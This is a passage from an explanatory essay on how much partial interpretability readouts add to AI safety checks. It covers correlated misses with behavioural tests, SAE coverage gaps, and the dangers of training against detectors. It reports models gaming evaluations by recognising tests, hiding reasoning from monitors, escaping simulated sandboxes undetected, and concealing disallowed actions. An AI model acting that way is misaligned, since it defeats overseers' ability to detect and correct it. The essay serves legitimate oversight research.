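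Neel Nanda argues for this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay responds to a popular argument that developers have to read a model's internals because a deceptive model can write whatever they want to read, but would find it much harder to fake its own activations. Nanda used to believe this, but now thinks people who make the argument hold behavioural tests, which look only at what a model writes and does, to a stricter standard than interpretability. Readouts miss things too, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. A capable model might also learn to organize its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

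Nanda is more optimistic about using internals to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find anything is only weak evidence that the model is aligned. The formula for a clean reading has the same asymmetry. To get around it, an auditor would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and Nanda can't say whether that is 90% or 99.99%.

One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where a deception mechanism might be. Others replied that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. They also doubted that a rebuilt activation contains only what researchers understand, since the exact strengths of its features could carry extra information.

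So far this resembles the case for a near-complete account, but Nanda concludes that developers should combine whatever methods they have, because no current line of research is likely to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems. That applies to behavioural tests as much as to readouts. Nanda tentatively defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and is not very confident in this forecast, mainly because large numbers of AI researchers could change what is possible.

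Different readouts would do different jobs in such a combination. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and they can trigger a more intensive check when they fire. Researchers could use SAEs and similar tools to search for problems that nobody expected. If a model does something strange, researchers can use a readout to form a hypothesis about why, then test it by other means. Those tests matter because a readout's alarm may not persuade anyone by itself. Nanda also doesn't expect probes to become reliable enough to work alone. When a reader pointed to a deception probe with a reported accuracy of 95–99%, Nanda replied that it would be a shock if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

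### Why two teams changed their priorities

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, and described their disappointment with their own and others' progress towards it. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but they saw no sign that the remaining error was going away, and nobody could say how small it needed to be.

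The team learned more when it gave SAEs practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but simpler tools did better for concepts that researchers could already name. The team now judges its methods by such tasks and thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged the same way, though it still considers that work one reasonable bet among several.

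Its main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

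The researchers understood very little of Sonnet 4.5's internals, but by changing its activations they repaired a test that had stopped working. Changing activations goes further than a readout, though the direction they used is the same kind that a simple probe uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that a general difficulty with this method is showing that behaviour changed because the model stopped suspecting a test, and not because the intervention disturbed something else.

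Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with disappointment. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also worries that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write.

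An investigation of this kind requires a much less complete readout than a claim that a model is safe. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and developers should respond differently in each case. To tell which it was, researchers have to explain only that action, so they don't need to list everything else the model represents.

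Critics worry that this view sets the bar too low. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that much of AI safety research no longer even aspires to solve misalignment, but considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work. Defenders answered that partial measures can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress in the world comes from such measures. A set of partial measures can achieve less the more often they all miss the same danger.

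### How much a second check adds

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summed up the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to catch the rest. Such a readout would catch a dangerous concept 81% of the time if the concept were typical and appeared only once. A developer who relied on the readout alone would then miss about one danger in five, which is far too many.

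Now suppose that a developer also runs behavioural tests, which miss one danger in five as well, and investigates if either check raises an alarm. A danger gets through only if both checks miss it. The chance of that is

q² + r × q(1 − q)

where q is the miss rate of each check and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the chance that both miss if they do so independently. The second adds the overlap, where q(1 − q) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that has a chance q of happening. With q = 20%, the formula gives 4% + r × 16%.

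| Correlation r | Dangers that both checks miss | Share of the tests' misses that the readout catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The readout has a detection rate of 80% in every row, but the rows differ in how well it detects the dangers that the behavioural tests miss, which are the only ones where it makes a difference. With a prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for each check, two clean results leave a 0.5% chance of danger if both the misses and the false alarms are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1.5%. If the checks always miss the same dangers, the second check adds only false alarms, and the chance is 2.4%, no better than the 2.3% that one clean result leaves.

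A less accurate readout can be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with those of the behavioural tests. If the tests miss 20% of dangers, adding a readout that independently misses half of all dangers brings the joint miss rate down to 10%. Adding a readout that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the tests' misses, brings it down to 12%. Ranking these two readouts by detection rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

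The 4% figure also assumes that either check can raise the alarm alone. If a probe instead selects which transcripts go to a more resource-intensive check, as Nanda suggests, a danger is caught only if both flag it. If each independently misses 20% of dangers, the pair misses 36%, which is worse than either alone. In return, the false alarm rate is 0.25% if false alarms are also independent, compared with almost 10% when either check can raise the alarm. A developer who uses a probe this way should therefore make it very sensitive and let the second check filter out the false alarms.

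### Behavioural checks are getting weaker

A readout also becomes more valuable if the checks around it get worse, even when the readout itself doesn't improve. Suppose the behavioural tests' miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Out of 100 dangerous models, an independent readout with a miss rate of 20% now catches 32 that the tests miss, up from 16. If the readout's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the tests' misses, it catches 22, up from 8.

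There is good evidence of a change in this direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and tracks their monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Developers commonly use one model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

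One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

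Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

Monitors that see only a model's actions are also becoming less effective. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

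Developers report the same trend. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team fears that more of a model's thinking will go unwritten as models become more capable. If so, the problem will grow even if nobody trains a model to hide anything.

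All this makes internal readouts more important but doesn't improve them. A readout can make up for the loss of reasoning from the text only if that reasoning remains legible in the activations.

### Whether the misses overlap

Nanda's argument for combining a readout with other checks requires the readout to have some signal and to be "de-correlated" from those checks. The essay gives no estimate of the correlation, and there doesn't seem to be a published estimate for any readout and set of behavioural tests. There are some reasons to expect the correlation to be high and others to expect it to be low.

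The most encouraging reason to include a readout is that it may have more to find when a behavioural test fails. If a model passes a test because it suspects it is being tested, it has to represent that suspicion somewhere. Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since the internal method worked on the same problem that had made the tests fail. The correlation between the two checks' misses could even be negative. If each check misses 20% of dangers, the correlation can go as low as −0.25, at which point they never miss the same danger.

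The evaluation-awareness results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the overlap is incomplete, since the NLA and the model's written reasoning each revealed suspicions that the other didn't. But nobody knows how many suspicions neither revealed, so nobody can calculate the correlation.

However, behavioural tests and activation readouts often rely on the same test inputs. If a dangerous behaviour needs a trigger that no test contains, the model will behave well in every transcript and its activations may show nothing unusual, so both checks can miss the behaviour.

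Dangers also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose half are crude and half are subtle, and that each check catches all the crude ones but misses 40% of the subtle ones. Each check still misses 20% overall. Even if their misses among the subtle dangers are independent, 8% of all dangers get past both checks, twice the 4% found by multiplying the two overall rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, although the tools have no flaw in common. If a model is skilled enough to deceive both its testers and a readout, the overlap will be larger still.

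Overlap in what the checks miss matters more as developers add checks. Five independent checks that each miss 20% of dangers would together miss about 0.03%, which would meet Nanda's standard of 99.9%. But if none of them can detect a particular 2% of dangers, adding more checks of the same kinds will not bring the joint miss rate below 2%.

Researchers could measure the correlation between the two checks' misses by running both on the same set of models, each with a planted fault, and counting the faults that neither finds. Planting the faults lets them know a fault is there even when both checks miss it. The set would need to be large. With 20 models and miss rates of 20%, they would expect about one joint miss if the checks were independent and two or three if the correlation were 0.5, a difference that could easily come from chance. With 200 models, the expected numbers would be 8 and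 24.

The planted faults would also have to resemble the dangers that developers worry about. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model telling itself that it should lie now, and then fail on real strategic deception. Measuring the correlation between two checks' misses on easy faults could be just as misleading. Until someone measures it on realistic faults, a developer with two checks that each catch 80% of dangers can't tell whether together they miss 4% or 20%.

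## The view that a partial readout can be worse than none

Some critics think a partial readout can do harm because a developer who inspects part of a model and finds nothing may take more risk than one who never looked.

A well-known objection from decision theory is I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent person always prefers to collect free evidence before a decision rather than ignore it. Roughly, someone who has the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it, and will choose differently only if the evidence makes another choice look better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of this argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

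Suppose that releasing a harmless model is worth 1 unit, releasing a dangerous one costs 20, and holding a model back is worth 0. If the chance of danger is 10%, release is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, so the developer holds the model back. Now the developer gets a readout with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Releasing only after a clean reading is worth

0.855 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.455

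With a detection rate of 20%, the same policy would be worth 0.855 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.745. A developer who knows the rate is 20% will therefore hold the model back whatever the readout shows, which is worth 0, so the weak readout is useless to this developer but does no harm.

The readout does harm if its detection rate is 20% but the developer believes it is 80%. The developer then releases the model after a clean reading and loses 0.745 on average, whereas a developer with no readout would have lost nothing. In this example, a clean reading justifies release only if the detection rate is above about 57%.

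The effect of a readout also depends on what the developer would have done without it. If releasing a dangerous model carries a loss of 5 instead of 20, release has an expected value of 0.4 with no inspection, so the developer would release anyway. The same overrated readout now raises the expected value to 0.455, because the developer holds the model back after an alarm. Trusting a readout too much therefore does damage when a clean reading leads someone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

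Philosophers disagree about how far Good's theorem extends. Graves proves a version for uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how they decide. That could include an auditor who can say only that the detection rate is between 20% and 80%. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false as it stands, and that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. A developer who will release the model whatever the readout shows is not following that advice.

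In the standard setting, extra evidence never harms a fully calibrated decision-maker in expectation, provided that it is free and that collecting it does not change the model. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, gives the traditional reply to apparent exceptions, which is that they involve a hidden cost. A readout can therefore do harm only if someone misjudges what it can detect, uses it to shape or select the models it will later inspect, or gives up money, time or other checks to get it.

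### Looking where the team expects the danger

Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 features that sound most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team misjudges what this inspection can detect. Suppose the dictionary has a million features and the danger depends on one of them. A random sample of 1,000 would include that feature only 0.1% of the time. Choosing features by their descriptions could do far better, which is a good reason to do it. But the detection rate is then the chance that a dangerous feature has a dangerous-sounding description, and the team's inspection doesn't measure that chance.

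If a dangerous feature has a 50% chance of having a suspicious-sounding description, and the team checks only features with such descriptions and never misses a danger among them, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of danger to 5.3%. All of the remaining risk lies in features with harmless-sounding descriptions, so checking another 1,000 suspicious-sounding features would hardly reduce it. This calculation also leaves out the concepts that dictionaries miss altogether.

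In the survey's example, the team inspects the model after safety training. That training may have weakened the obviously malicious features but not the others. If so, the team is looking where it is least likely to find anything.

Barez and colleagues describe other ways an analysis can seem more complete than it is. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately using a different computation from the model's. A feature can have a clear description but no effect on the model's behavior. A circuit can account for every test example and still leave out a backup route. A team might therefore remove a circuit for deception and report success while the backup takes over.

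Even careful researchers make this kind of mistake. In 2023, one group published an explanation of how small networks learn group operations from abstract algebra. In 2024, another group argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third group showed that both were incomplete.

Tools can also fail without anyone noticing. If a monitor relies on a feature that stops tracking its concept on unfamiliar inputs, the alarms stop without an error message, and the result looks the same as it would for a harmless model.

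One remedy is the coverage statement the survey recommends, backed by behavioural and adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification. "We checked 1,000 of a million features, chosen by their descriptions" prompts a reader to ask how often dangerous features have dangerous-sounding descriptions, while "we found no sign of deception" does not. The statement helps if it stops a decision-maker from treating a 20% detection rate as 80%. But it doesn't give the actual detection rate, and an exact coverage percentage could make a reader more confident than the evidence justifies.

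### The problems that survive selection

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of them flawed, and screens them with a readout that detects 80% of the flawed models and raises no false alarms. The developer discards the 16 models it flags. Of the 84 that remain, 4 are flawed. The screening was worthwhile because it reduced the share of flawed models from 20% to 4.8%.

But those 4 are the flawed models that the readout missed. If it missed them because their flaws are outside its range, a second scan will miss them too, so the detection rate drops from 80% for the original flawed models to zero for these 4. A developer who still assumes 80% will believe that a second clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.0%, and a third to 0.2%, while the true figure stays at 4.8%. Rescanning helps only with flaws that the readout missed by chance, for example because it sampled the wrong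 tokens.

Training against a readout is riskier than screening with it, because training changes the model. If a developer penalizes a model whenever the readout raises an alarm, the model might lose the flaw, or it might keep the flaw in a form that the readout can't show. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described both effects in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," and argued that such training selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

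In the example with 100 models, suppose training makes every model pass. If it does so only by hiding flaws, 20 models are still flawed, and the readout can no longer find any of them. The developer would have done better to use the readout only after training, to screen the models. Screening leaves 4.8% of the accepted models flawed, and to match that, training would have to actually fix at least 16 of the 20.

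Matt MacDermott makes a similar comparison in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose 90% of a developer's ideas for training an aligned model fail, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains a model to pass, and a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, the chance probably stays at about 10%.

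In MacDermott's analogy, a person wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. This works well if the person asks strangers in the street, but not if they put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, because anyone can then look up the translation.

In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass the screening test, so the developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes. Readers pointed out that the ideas might succeed or fail together, since alignment could be easy enough for most of them to work or so hard that none do. MacDermott accepts that screening achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

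Screening and training are also not fully separate, because developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, which selects to some degree for models that pass. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are better used in training and others are better kept out of it.

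In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training models with a lie detector can make them honest or teach them to evade it, depending partly on the share of lies the detector catches.

Selection can also distort comparisons between model generations. In a toy model in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), true alignment falls from 90.0% to 47.8% as scale increases. An audit's score reflects only known failures. By the paper's formula, an audit that uncovers half of the hidden failures at the start and only 5% at the end would score about 95% both times. The paper describes such a decline in detection as plausible for behaviour selected to evade audits. An audit's score is only an upper limit on true alignment unless we know what share of the failures it uncovers.

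### What a readout can displace

A readout also does harm if it leads an organisation to weaken a better check. Take again the behavioural tests that miss 20% of dangers and the readout that independently misses 50%, which together miss 10%. Suppose the developer cuts the tests to save money, so that they also miss 50%. The two checks together now miss 25%, which is more than the original tests missed alone. If the developer believes that the readout misses only 20%, it will put the joint miss rate at 10% and wrongly conclude that the cut has not made the checks any worse.

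A clean reading can also lead a developer to give a model more users or more access. A developer who mistakes a detection rate of 20% for 80% will estimate a 2.3% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 8.6%, and may decide to release it to four times as many people. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the expected harm would then be about 3.4 times what it would have been without the readout.

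Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early and broad case for such worries in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie argues that studying a model's internals easily creates a false sense of understanding, and gives the example of spending five hours on a theory of small transformers and gaining much more confidence than understanding. Segerie also argues that researchers can read too much into their tools, citing work showing that most methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision are misleading.

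Segerie suspects that some safety research mainly serves to make the development of more capable AI look legitimate. A readout could do this no matter how few dangers it detects. Segerie also complains that people judge interpretability more leniently than other fields. In 2023, researchers found successful attacks on leading language models without analyzing the models' internals, and Segerie thinks the result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability.

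Another argument is that interpretability draws researchers away from other safety work. Segerie reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were on interpretability. Segerie preferred work on governance, on demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and on keeping models' written reasoning in plain English so that people could monitor it.

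Readers of the post replied that nobody can foresee the uses of a major scientific advance before it happens. One reader, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, replied that the other methods are even harder.

Some of this has changed since 2023, when Segerie thought that auditing models for deception with interpretability was out of reach. Anthropic has since used readouts in audits before release, although finding evaluation awareness is a lesser achievement than reliably detecting deception. In a later review of the post, Segerie accepts that some of its claims are now wrong and is more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and methods for steering models through their activations. AISI now finds that models need to write out less of their reasoning, so moving effort from readouts to monitoring written reasoning, one of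 Segerie's preferred alternatives, is less attractive than it was in 2023.

The worry about practical value has held up better, and interpretability researchers now raise it themselves. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) describes growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical effect, and proposes judging that work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Barez and colleagues add that the costs can be large. Training one kind of dictionary that spans several layers can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. They recommend that funders first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere.

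The evidence for displacement is stronger for research effort than for release decisions. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda describes the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) as experimental and "non-load-bearing". If that is right, readouts had not yet replaced much in Anthropic's release decisions. The risk will grow as developers rely on readouts more.

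### Readouts held in reserve

The usual remedy for selection is to keep at least one readout out of both training and the choice between models. In the earlier example, 4 of the 84 models that passed the first readout are flawed. A second readout that also detects 80% of flaws, and whose misses are independent of the first one's, should catch about 3 of those 4, leaving about 1% of the models that pass both readouts flawed. If the misses of the two readouts have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 1 or 2, and about 3% of the remaining models are flawed.

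A reserve readout can lose its value quickly. If it raises an alarm and the developer adjusts the model until the alarm stops, the developer is now also selecting for models that this readout doesn't flag. A later clean reading is then much weaker evidence than a clean first reading would have been.

Researchers disagree about whether all readouts of a model's internals should be reserved for checking models rather than training them. In an exchange with Nanda in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), and one who trains on both can still check the internals. A developer who trains on the internals too may have nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless somebody has shown that it teaches models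 to hide things, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

Nanda replies that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that internals may reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew somebody was watching. There are also many tools for reading internals, so if training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or a different kind of readout may still work. Nanda worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so during training, which could teach a model to represent a concept in ways no probe can easily read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. He says nobody yet knows how well this works, and he wants more research.

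Practical obstacles to using a model's internals in training may not hold developers back for long. Nanda expected that doing so would be very awkward in leading companies' training systems, but one reader disagreed and estimated that the necessary changes would take at most a few days.

Researchers could train models with planted faults against one readout, then measure how much worse the other readouts become at finding the faults that survive. Until then, a coverage statement should list the parts of the model the team examined and the readouts the developer used in training or selection.

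A stricter rule is to use a readout only to start investigations. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that evidence from a model's internals can guide the search for behaviour that will convince other people that the model is misaligned. It warns investigators not to push the model too hard, since enough pressure might make any model look misaligned.

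Under this rule, an alarm leads to more checks, but a clean reading never justifies fewer checks or a wider release. Overestimating the detection rate can't make a release riskier, because no decision depends on a clean reading. The developer still has to run the readout and follow up false alarms. The rule also gives up the benefit of a good readout. In the release example, a readout with a detection rate of 80% was worth 0.455 only because the developer was willing to release the model after a clean reading.

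## Which concepts feature dictionaries miss

Average coverage can be used to estimate the detection rate only if the concepts a dictionary misses are a random sample of the model's concepts. The three views of partial readouts differ on whether they are. If the dictionary mainly misses dangerous concepts, a clean reading is weak evidence of safety at any level of coverage. Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

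### Three reasons for a gap

Statisticians have the same problem when some people skip a survey question. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of a statistics textbook, describes the three categories of missing data based on this work.

Answers to a survey question about income are "missing completely at random" if everyone's answer is equally likely to be missing, for example because the post office lost some forms. They are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance depends only on things the analyst has recorded. Young people might skip the question more often, but among people of the same age, those who skip it earn as much as those who answer. The analyst can then correct for the gaps by comparing people of the same age. The answers are "missing not at random"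 if the chance still depends on the missing answer itself, as when people skip the question because they earn a lot. The analyst can't tell how large that effect is from the answers received.

For a dictionary, the closest equivalent to age is how often a concept appears in text, because auditors can count this for any concept they can name. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, 600 common and 400 rare, and a dictionary covers 540 of the common ones and 60 of the rare ones. Its overall coverage is 60%, but it covers 90% of the common concepts and 15% of the rare ones. The table shows what a clean reading would be worth in different cases, with the same prior (10%) and false-alarm rate (5%) as before. The calculations assume that the readout always fires on a concept the dictionary covers and that auditors always recognize the concept.

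| Why concepts are missing | Chance that the dictionary covers the danger | Chance of danger after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60% | 4.5% |
| Rarity, and the danger is a common concept | 90% | 1.2% |
| Rarity, and the danger is a rare concept | 15% | 9.0% |
| The danger itself | 5% | 10% |

An auditor who knows that rarity causes the gaps can look up the coverage for concepts about as common as the dangerous one, and use 90% or 15% instead of 60%. The auditor can't make this correction for the last row, where the dictionary misses concepts because they are dangerous. This could happen if, for example, a developer had trained the model against that dictionary. The dictionary's coverage of harmless concepts would look the same as before.

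Unlike a survey analyst, who knows which people didn't answer, an auditor has no list of the concepts a dictionary misses and has to infer the pattern of omissions from concepts the model is known to have.

### Why training favours common concepts

There is a good reason to expect a pattern, because SAE training rewards some concepts more than others. An SAE learns by minimizing a loss with two parts:

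loss = average of [ (distance from activation to rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the active features) ]

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct activations well using thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result. The penalty also reflects an assumption, stated in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that a whole body of text contains a great many concepts but a single sentence contains few. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token on average, out of as many as 34 million, and explained at least 65% of the variance. Some newer types of SAE fix the number of active features instead of penalizing them.

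A simplified calculation shows what this loss favours. Suppose a concept has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and has strength a on a share q of tokens. If the dictionary has no feature for it, the error is a² each time it occurs. If the dictionary has a feature that reports strength b, the cost is (a − b)² + λb, which is lowest when b = a − λ/2. The feature therefore reduces the average loss by

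q × (a − λ/2)²

as long as a is more than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 2 that occurs on one token in 1,000 saves 0.00225. A concept of the same strength that occurs on one token in a million saves a thousandth of that, and would need a strength of about 48 to be worth as much. A concept with a strength below 0.5 saves nothing, however common it is.

A dictionary has a limited number of features, so training may gain more from splitting a common concept into finer ones than from adding a rare concept. Both happen as dictionaries grow. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

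The same formula shows why feature dictionaries tend to miss a concept that is spread thinly over many directions. If a concept has strength 2 in one direction, a feature for it reduces the loss by 2.25 each time the concept occurs. If the same squared strength is spread over 16 directions, in a mix that changes from case to case, the strength in each direction is 0.5 and a feature for it doesn't reduce the loss at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument about reasoning. Words such as "wait" often appear when a model reasons. Under an idealized version of the SAE loss, the features capture the word and lose most of the reasoning. An auditor could likewise find a feature for a phrase that often accompanies deception and mistake it for a feature for deception.

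Overlap between concepts can also cause gaps. According to a theoretical analysis in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), concepts that share their dimensions with many others appear weaker in the dictionary than they really are, and some are missing entirely. On this account, the gaps depend on a concept's frequency, its strength and how the model stores it. They don't depend on whether the concept is dangerous, so a dictionary could miss dangerous concepts too.

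### Rare concepts

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first published in May 2024, includes a direct test of the effect of rarity. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model clearly represented the rest somehow, since it could list them.

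*Scaling Monosemanticity* took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. The dictionaries nearly always had features for elements that appeared often, and lacked them for elements that appeared rarely or never. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning features that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, because roughly 65% of its 34 million never fired. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 80 times as many.

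An analyst can come close to correcting for these gaps, because how often a concept's name appears in text predicts whether the dictionary has it. But the researchers chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and a concept like "intends to mislead the person reviewing this code" has no such name to count. They also trained the dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's own training text, so they could not tell whether a concept was missing because the dictionary had seen too few examples of it or because Sonnet had. Auditors can give the dictionary more examples, but that might not help if Sonnet saw too few to form a clear concept.

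Some concepts without their own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check dictionaries against a complete list. The most common feature was active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and the same number active at a time as in the data. All four explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

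Recovery depended on the type of SAE as well as on how rare the features were. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. These results come from artificial data whose features have random directions, and real models may arrange their concepts in ways that are easier or harder to learn.

Feature dictionaries for images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary for bird photographs that had no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs show.

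### Larger dictionaries with similar gaps

If the gaps were random, a larger or different dictionary should fill many of them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs leave out. An SAE's error on a token is the list of numbers left after subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original. They collected about 247,000 activations each from open models by Google and Meta, and tried to predict the error from the original activation with linear regression.

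A regression on the activation explained about half of the variance in the SAE errors and more than 90% of the variance in their size, although the figures varied between dictionaries (from 15% to 72% for the errors, and from 70% to 95% for their size). If an SAE left out only unrelated noise, the activation would not help predict what it left out. Engels and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space.

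They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. They could predict a larger dictionary's error on a token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by a fixed number. The larger dictionary's errors were smaller but fell mostly on the same passages. An auditor who uses a second, larger SAE as an extra check should therefore expect its misses to be correlated with those of the first. The study measured reconstruction errors, not missed concepts, so it doesn't show how strong that correlation is. A different kind of readout, such as the J-lens, might have gaps that are more independent of an SAE's.

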